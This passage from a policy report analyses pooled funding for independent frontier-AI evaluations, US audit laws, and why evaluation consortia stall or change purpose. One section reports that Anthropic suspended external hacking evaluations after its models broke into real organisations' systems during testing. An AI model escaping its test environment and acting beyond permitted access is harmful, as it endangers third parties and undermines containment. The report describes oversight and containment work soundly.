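For a hypothetical contract of $800,000, the payments might be $240,000, $240,000 and $320,000. The evaluator would still get exactly $800,000 if it found a serious fault early on, or if the developer withheld important records and the evaluator could conclude only that there was too little evidence. The design also rules out bonuses for finding more faults, which could encourage evaluators to exaggerate.

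Stage payments instead tempt evaluators to complete the plan and ignore anything surprising. Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to change their plans if they document and justify doing so. But an evaluator that has priced its work with little margin would still lose money by following an unexpected lead, unless the administrator approved more funding.

### What each developer would pay

Kalkar and colleagues want fees to reflect the expected amount of evaluation work. The simplest version is:

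Fee = total budget × (developer's workload ÷ total workload)

Suppose five developers share a $20m budget. The evaluations cost $13m, and the other four accounts cost $7m regardless of how many developers take part. The fund expects 1,000 person-weeks of evaluation, 400 of them for Developer A, so A pays $20m × 400/1,000, or $8m.

| Developer | Person-weeks | Fee if all five pay | Fee if B leaves and the others cover the gap |
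|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | $8m | $9.20m |
| B | 300 | $6m | Nothing |
| C | 150 | $3m | $3.45m |
| D | 100 | $2m | $2.30m |
| E | 50 | $1m | $1.15m |
| Total | 1,000 | $20m | $16.10m |

If the fund is voluntary and B leaves, income falls to $14m. The fund can save $3.9m by no longer evaluating B, but it still needs $16.1m, so it is $2.1m short. If it kept testing B's public models just as thoroughly, it would be $6m short.

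The other four can close the smaller gap by paying 15% more, but the higher fees give them a reason to leave too. If A left next, the three remaining developers would need to raise $10.9m between them. C's fee would rise to $5.45m, 82% more than it paid at the start, for the same amount of evaluation. A real fund would probably cut its other accounts before this happened, starting with work that nobody needs immediately, such as new shared tests.

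Under compulsory rules, B can't leave while it still builds frontier models. If it refuses to pay, it still owes the fund $6m and the other fees stay the same. The fund may have to sue for the money and pay its evaluators in the meantime, so Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay in advance and the fund to hold reserves.

If B closes, the $2.1m gap appears under compulsory rules too. But the others can't leave when their fees rise, so one departure doesn't lead to another.

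Charging by workload gives a developer a reason to argue that its new model barely differs from the last one, because deeper testing raises its bill. Kalkar and colleagues would limit these arguments by estimating workloads in advance and grouping them into bands. A fee based on the developer's size avoids them entirely, because an extra evaluation wouldn't change what the developer owes. The PCAOB does something similar by dividing its costs among listed companies according to their market value.

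### Objections to a pooled fund

An administrator that gets all its income from a few developers could become as reluctant to upset them as an evaluator they paid directly. Compulsory fees reduce this pressure but don't remove it. Kalkar and colleagues cite the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews. The companies can't refuse to pay, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand, which gives the companies regular opportunities to press for what they want.

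Fixed terms, published rules, independent audits of the accounts and budget approval by a public body would help. But the committee assigning the work would need people who understand frontier AI and have no ties to developers or evaluators, and there aren't many. Assigning evaluations at random would leave the committee with fewer decisions for anyone to influence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, lists random assignment as a research priority. The draw would have to be limited to evaluators with the right speciality, or a team that knows only hacking might be given a virology test.

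A fund could also be too slow. A committee that invited bids for every release would often choose an evaluator after the model was public. The AI Safety Fund's ten-month wait suggests that delays could be long, although a research competition is harder to judge than a routine assignment.

Qualifying evaluators in advance and assigning each developer a team for a year or two would be faster. The team would already know the developer's systems when a new model arrived. Such long assignments would bring back some of the closeness that a fund should prevent, so the rotation that Koivula and Tlaie propose would be essential. Evaluators could bid against each other for these assignments, and the reserve could pay for urgent work.

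Smaller firms might struggle with the fees. In the example, Developer E's $1m fee would be 5% of its revenue if it earned $20m a year, while A's $8m fee would be 0.04% if it earned $20bn. Kalkar and colleagues favour a sliding scale, under which larger companies would cover part of the cost of evaluating smaller ones. Another option is to exempt firms below a certain size, as most bills on frontier AI do. But a small firm can still build a dangerous model, so subsidising its evaluation seems better than exempting it when the risk is high.

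A voluntary fund has no legal power to collect money from a developer that never signed, but it can bind its members. It could make them sign contracts for several years, as in the garment industry, or pay several years' fees upfront into a trust, with no right to reclaim them. These measures would have stopped member B from leaving overnight.

A developer could make its compulsory $6m payment and still refuse to show the evaluator its training records. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator with binding authority settle such disputes, so their design needs a law that covers access as well as payment.

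### Which US laws create demand for outside evaluation?

In 2026 several US states passed laws on outside evaluation, and members of Congress proposed federal rules. The state entries below come from a survey by Kalkar and colleagues that covers legislation up to October 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Must developers get an outside assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | No |
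| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | No, but AI auditors must register by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers need one every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the US House in July 2026, not passed by 1 December | Yes |

Under California's SB 813, an organisation can earn official status as an independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing the state's Government Operations Agency its expertise, independence and methods. This may help a developer or its customers recognise a competent evaluator, but the law doesn't require anyone to hire one.

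The Illinois law creates demand for auditors, who must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. Kalkar and colleagues mention no pooled fund in the law, so developers will presumably pay the auditors themselves. If Illinois interprets financial independence as only a ban on owning shares, an auditor could earn most of its income from one developer and still qualify.

Connecticut has tried an incentive instead. A May 2026 law set up a pilot in which up to five approved independent verification organisations (IVOs) can assess AI systems. Assessment is voluntary, but passing can support a company's case in civil lawsuits. That could make an evaluation worth paying for, though it also gives companies a strong reason to want a favourable one.

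The FRONTIER Act, which Kalkar and colleagues call the FRONTIER AI Act, would go furthest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two size thresholds for companies that train frontier models, measured over the previous three years:

- A large developer has revenue above $50m and has spent at least $1bn on AI development. It must hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows its own safety framework.
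- A very large developer has revenue above $5bn and has spent at least $10bn on AI development. It must also hire a licensed IVO, which would continually assess whether its precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

The bill lets a developer pay its compliance auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and licensed IVOs would have to report where their money comes from. But as introduced, the bill appears to let the developer choose its evaluator.

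It tries to prevent leniency through licensing instead. The Commerce Department could revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This would make a lenient report much riskier for the evaluator. The threat is weaker for faults that are never discovered.

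Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill because it would create a competitive market of licensed verifiers. Competition could reward better methods, and it avoids depending on one administrator's judgement. But if developers choose their own evaluators, evaluators also compete to be the most agreeable, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned in 2023. Licensing sets a minimum standard but gives developers no reason to choose an evaluator who exceeds it. A pooled fund could keep the competition and have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

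Other federal proposals concern the bodies that would oversee evaluation. An earlier draft from the same sponsors would have given CAISI $300m over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is five times as much per year as in the House science committee's bill. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Brokerages generally have to join that authority and pay it fees, so a close copy would have the compulsory income that a voluntary AI fund lacks.

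The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees the same day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte.

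Trahan's office had said the original bill would "federalize" frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which could have displaced the Illinois audits before they began. The rewritten bill would override only less strict state laws, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Unless Congress passes the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, Trahan will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for independent audits before developers release covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

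## Why consortia stall, change purpose or close

Compulsory fees would protect a pooled fund when a developer leaves, but a shared evaluation body can run into trouble even when its funding is secure. A federal agency hosts the NIST AI Consortium and members pay their own staff, yet the consortium has very little public output for 2025.

### Five outcomes

People say that a body has "stalled" or "failed" when any of five different things has happened to it.

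| Outcome | Definition | Record that would show it | What else could explain that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactivity | The body still exists, but its meetings, tests and publications have almost stopped | A long gap between dated activities | Confidential work, slow publication or a neglected website |
| Change of purpose | The body carries on with a different aim | Charters, agreements and work plans from before and after | A new label on the same work |
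| Loss of the host | The legal body that employs the staff and holds the money closes or withdraws | A closure notice, or a transfer of money and contracts | A planned move to a better host |
| Departure of members | An organisation stops taking part | A resignation letter or unpaid dues | A merger, a change of name or late paperwork, if the only record is a missing name |
| Suspension after an incident | Testing stops because something went wrong, and the people in charge intend to restart it | A dated halt with a reason, followed by a restart | A convenient excuse to end work that had already lost support |

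One of these outcomes can lead to another. When the Meridian Institute closed, for example, the AI Safety Fund lost its host, and the fund's applicants waited longer for an answer.

Inactivity is the hardest to establish, because the evidence is mostly a lack of published work. A consortium's working group on biological weapons could meet every week for a year without publishing anything. An official statement that work will "resume" is much better evidence than a website with no updates, because it comes from someone who knows what happened during the gap.

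A new name is also weak evidence of a new purpose, and judging whether the purpose changed requires comparing the work before and after the change. The international network of institutes, for example, dropped "safety" from its name and still finished its guide to testing models a few months later.

### The NIST consortium from 2024 to 2026

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024. NIST set it up to support the new US AI Safety Institute, whose finances were unclear at the time. VentureBeat reported that senators from both parties had requested $10m to help establish the institute, but that outsiders did not seem to know the status of the request.

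The consortium was reasonably busy in its first year. Its members first met in person in December 2024 at the University of Maryland, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. They presented findings on how to test models for chemical and biological misuse, an assessment of safeguards against deliberate misuse, and a template companies could use to voluntarily report how they manage risks. NIST dates the meeting to 7 December, but Werner (2024), in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, gives 3 December, which is more likely because 7 December was a Saturday. Werner also describes the meeting as open only to members. NIST expected to accept new applicants in 2025.

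Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. His party's platform had promised to repeal President Biden's 2023 order on AI (The National, 2026). Three days later, he signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. By February, Fortune (2025) was discussing the possible gutting of the institute that the consortium supported. But the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing a few weeks earlier.

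The clearest public evidence of the consortium's work in 2025 is a January workshop at which about 140 experts discussed the tools that AI agents use, such as web browsers and programs that run code. Participants suggested seven ways of classifying these tools, including by what they let an agent do, how much harm they could cause and how easily a person could monitor their use. In August, NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* presented two draft classifications based on the discussion. One sorts tools by function, and the other sorts agents by whether their tools can change things or only read them and whether the agent works with trusted material.

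This work was useful because developers and evaluators need common terms before they can compare agents. But the August publication describes a January workshop, so it isn't evidence that anyone was meeting in August. The workshop may even have taken place before the change of administration.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the consortium help build a measurement science to promote the development of AI. NIST acted on this ten months later, on 29 May 2026, when it renamed the consortium, widened its scope and invited new members. This was FedScoop's first news of the group "in some time". On an undated web page, NIST uses the new name and does not mention safety, but still tells organisations to wait for a chance to join, so it probably changed the wording on its website before the announcement.

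### Was the consortium inactive?

NIST's documents give conflicting signs of how active the consortium was. NIST described the research as "ongoing" in its official notice of the renaming. On the same day, it announced that it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security, which must therefore have stopped. Two months later, it told members to expect activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. The last two statements fit a consortium that was barely working, and "ongoing" is standard language in such notices.

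The reason activity fell is less clear. The timing suggests a political cause, because documented work declined after the change of administration and increased once the consortium's aims matched the new policy. But the federal government also shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025, which would have interrupted the consortium under any president. Officials may also have been reluctant to start projects under agreements they expected to rewrite.

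Nothing suggests that the consortium ran out of money. But members that wanted to continue could not simply carry on, because NIST organised the meetings. Relying on a public host saves members money, but it also makes the consortium depend on the host's continued interest.

### A lost safety mission or a wider measurement mission?

Critics can make a strong case from the wording alone. In 2024 NIST wanted the consortium to lay "the foundation for AI safety across the world". The 2026 announcement refers to innovation, adoption and promoting American AI systems. The only paragraph members may use to describe the consortium publicly mentions "innovative and secure" AI but does not contain the word "safe". According to its page for applicants, NIST chose some of the new focus areas to fit "current domestic priorities", so the next administration could presumably choose others.

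Defenders can point to the work plan. The table matches the areas members worked on in 2024 with the nearest of the six new task groups. NIST has not published such a comparison, and some of the matches are only approximate.

| Work area in 2024 | Nearest task group in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Managing the risks of generative AI | Annotation for AI Risks and Validity, which will help build tools for assessing risks and impacts |
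| Synthetic content | None, though the group known as BENGAL covers misinformation |
| Evaluations | AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods, and a group writing early drafts of testing standards |
| Red teaming | None, though BENGAL covers models' susceptibility to attack |
| Model safety and security | Chemical and Biological Security |
| No direct equivalent | AI Documentation Cards, which will write templates for describing data, models and tests |

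BENGAL, short for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, works with the research agency of the US intelligence services. It studies faults in language models, such as leaks of sensitive information and bad reasoning, so that intelligence analysts can use the models with confidence. A safety researcher might study the same faults for a different reason.

Measurement was also part of the consortium from the start. When METR joined in 2024, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in a collection of members' statements published by NIST that she looked forward to advancing "AI evaluation science as a field and practice". The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote in the same collection that it was joining to support the creation of safe AI. Organisations that joined to work on measurement have lost less than those that joined to promote safety.

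More recently, NIST has planned another group on what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Developers of highly capable agents would discuss how to respond when an agent acts outside its task, which is a safety subject regardless of the consortium's name.

The consortium's stated purpose has clearly changed, but its planned work has changed much less, and plans may not be carried out. If the chemical and biological group publishes methods that developers then use, the view that the consortium still works on measurement will look right. If the consortium produces only templates and advice on adoption, the critics will have been right to read so much into the wording.

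### Who is still a member?

Existing members did not have to reapply in 2026, but they did have to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST sent drafts to every original member whose agreement was still active, so some agreements had apparently lapsed already. Previously, a company with no interest in the consortium could remain a member indefinitely without doing anything, but now it presumably had to sign the amendment to stay.

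NIST's October 2026 member list has 190 entries, while NIST had earlier counted more than 280 organisations. The consortium appears to have lost about a third of its members. Founding members missing from the list include Accenture, Hugging Face, Stanford, SecureBio and the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

Some of the missing organisations no longer exist in the same form. Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific and Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, and both buyers are on the list. Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit that helped people claim public benefits, closed in 2024. Others may still be negotiating their amendments, or may not have noticed the email. These absences should therefore not be counted as protest resignations. A few entries also appear to list the same university twice, so even 190 is slightly too high.

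The frontier developers have stayed, along with METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Some of these evaluators and safety groups would probably have let their agreements lapse if they thought the consortium had abandoned everything they cared about. But staying requires little of them, so their continued membership is a weak endorsement.

### A suspension after a safety failure

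On 23 July 2026, Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities because the models had got into real organisations' systems in a series of incidents during testing. It later resumed the evaluations.

A shortage of money probably did not cause the halt, since Anthropic announced its costly agreement with Accenture less than two months later. The halt also does not seem to have been an excuse to end unwelcome testing, because Anthropic restarted the work and then gave outside evaluators more access than before. The account of the halt comes mainly from Anthropic, but a company has little to gain by inventing its own safety failure.

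A single developer made this decision, but the same risk is more serious for a consortium. If six developers share a test environment and someone finds that it does not contain the models properly, the consortium should stop testing all six developers' models. Six separate environments would be wasteful, but they would be less likely to fail together. A consortium that tests hacking skills therefore needs a second environment or a plan for working while the first is shut down.

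A consortium needs money for the weeks when it can't test. An evaluator that earns a fee for each completed test loses income during a halt, which gives it a reason to restart early. One with a standing budget can use the time to repair the test environment. Suspending tests after a serious incident can be a sign of good management, and never doing so would be more worrying.

### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

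The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. It brings companies together with universities and campaign groups to discuss responsible uses of AI. Although never an evaluation consortium, it had the same problem of keeping companies and their critics in one organisation.

Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote in a public letter that it had not seen the Partnership change the attitudes of its member companies or get them to consult civil society systematically. The two also differed over facial recognition. Access Now wanted a ban on uses that enable mass surveillance, while the Partnership had published material explaining how the technology works.

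The letter is good evidence of why Access Now left the Partnership. Its complaint was specific, and the Partnership did include companies whose products Access Now wanted to restrict. A campaign group gains some credibility from a principled exit, so the letter may give only the reason Access Now wanted people to believe, but there is no need to look for a hidden motive.

Without the letter, the cause of that departure would have been much harder to identify. Baidu, the Chinese search company, let its membership lapse in the same year. Press reports mentioned both the cost of membership and strained relations between China and the United States, and either could have been decisive. A list of members would show that both organizations had left, but not why.

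Access Now's exit did not threaten the Partnership's finances, since companies and foundations provided most of its money. The Partnership survived and is still a member of the NIST consortium, but losing a critic weakened its claim to speak for more than the industry. An evaluation consortium could lose its independent members in the same way without any visible change in its budget, whereas the loss of one of the Frontier Model Forum's six developers would appear in its accounts within a year.

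### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chip companies founded SEMATECH in 1987, when Japanese manufacturers were taking their customers. The US government, through the Defense Department's research agency, paid half of the consortium's budget of about $200m a year. Members paid the other half, each contributing 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1m and a maximum of $15m.

Members also lent about 220 of the roughly 400 technical staff, usually for six months to two and a half years. The assignees worked at a common site in Austin, Texas, and then took what they had learned back to their employers.

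SEMATECH changed its purpose within a few years. It had planned to develop manufacturing processes in its own factory, but its members were rivals and did not want to reveal their best methods to each other. It put more of its money into helping the American companies that supplied chip-making machines. All members needed better machines and could get them this way without disclosing secrets.

LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris followed. Departing members complained about the new direction, and the dues were another reason to leave. They could also expect to buy many of the improved machines without paying for the research, which is the free-rider problem in a different industry. It is not clear from the record how much each reason mattered to each company.

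In 1994 SEMATECH's board decided to stop asking for federal money, and the last of it came in fiscal 1996, but the members kept paying. SEMATECH then admitted foreign companies, which would have conflicted with its earlier purpose of helping American firms compete against them. It lasted almost two more decades, until large members including Intel withdrew and a New York state university absorbed much of what remained in the mid-2010s.

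Economists have tried to measure what SEMATECH achieved. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D Subsidies*, tested two explanations of why companies might form such a consortium:

- Companies do too little research that rivals can copy, and a consortium commits them to doing more. Members' research spending should then rise.
- Companies duplicate each other's research, and a consortium lets them share it. Members' spending should then fall.

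They compared members with other American chip companies and found that members spent about $300m a year less on research than they otherwise would have. This supports the second explanation. It also helps explain why the members continued without the government, since companies have a reason to keep a consortium going if it saves them more than they pay in dues.

The members were mostly larger than the companies that stayed out, so spending in the two groups might have diverged even without SEMATECH. The estimate also measures only savings, not whether chips improved. American companies regained market share in the early 1990s, and supporters gave SEMATECH some of the credit, but Intel's success with microprocessors and Japan's economic slump are at least equally plausible causes.

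AI developers could save money on shared tests in a similar way. But SEMATECH worked on machines that all its members wanted to improve, and it did not judge any member's chips. A consortium that publishes unflattering results about its members' models is less attractive to them.

### The cases compared

| Case | Outcome | Best-supported cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Probable inactivity from early 2025 to mid-2026, then a change of purpose | The new administration's policy | Strong for the change of purpose, weak for the inactivity |
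| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Change of purpose | The new administration's policy | Strong |
| International network of institutes | Change of purpose, at least in name | Its members' new priorities | Moderate, because its work on testing continued |
| AI Safety Fund | Loss of the host | The Meridian Institute's finances | Strong |
| US institute's arrangement with Scale AI | Possible inactivity | Unknown, though both parties changed within months | Weak |
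| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations | Suspension after an incident | A safety failure during testing | Strong, though mainly from Anthropic's account |
| Partnership on AI | Departure of Access Now | Disagreement over its influence on companies | Strong on the stated reasons |
| SEMATECH | Change of purpose, then departure of three members | Rivals' secrecy, then dissatisfaction with the new direction | Moderate |
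| Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons, METR | None so far | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The table excludes the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic because neither company had promised to repeat it, so it could not have stalled.

A shortage of money was clearly the main cause in only one of the eight troubled cases, the AI Safety Fund, and there the host was short of money, not the Fund. Eight cases are far too few to conclude that money rarely matters. Even if they were a random sample of all troubled bodies, the 95% confidence interval for the share with money as the main cause would run from under 1% to about 53%.

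The cases are also not a random sample. The first two involve one agency under one administration, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two, and American policy may have influenced the international network as well. SEMATECH and the Partnership on AI are included because much has been written about them. A small consortium that ran out of money and closed without an announcement would leave almost no record, so the table probably understates financial failure. The three bodies with no trouble so far are mostly young. The Forum is three years old, and SEMATECH had not yet lost a member at that age.

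A few cases can still refute a sweeping claim. Anthropic's halt shows that a secure budget isn't enough to keep testing going, and SEMATECH shows that a consortium can outlive its government funding. To find out how common each cause is, researchers would need to follow a full set of these bodies from their founding, including those that closed unnoticed.
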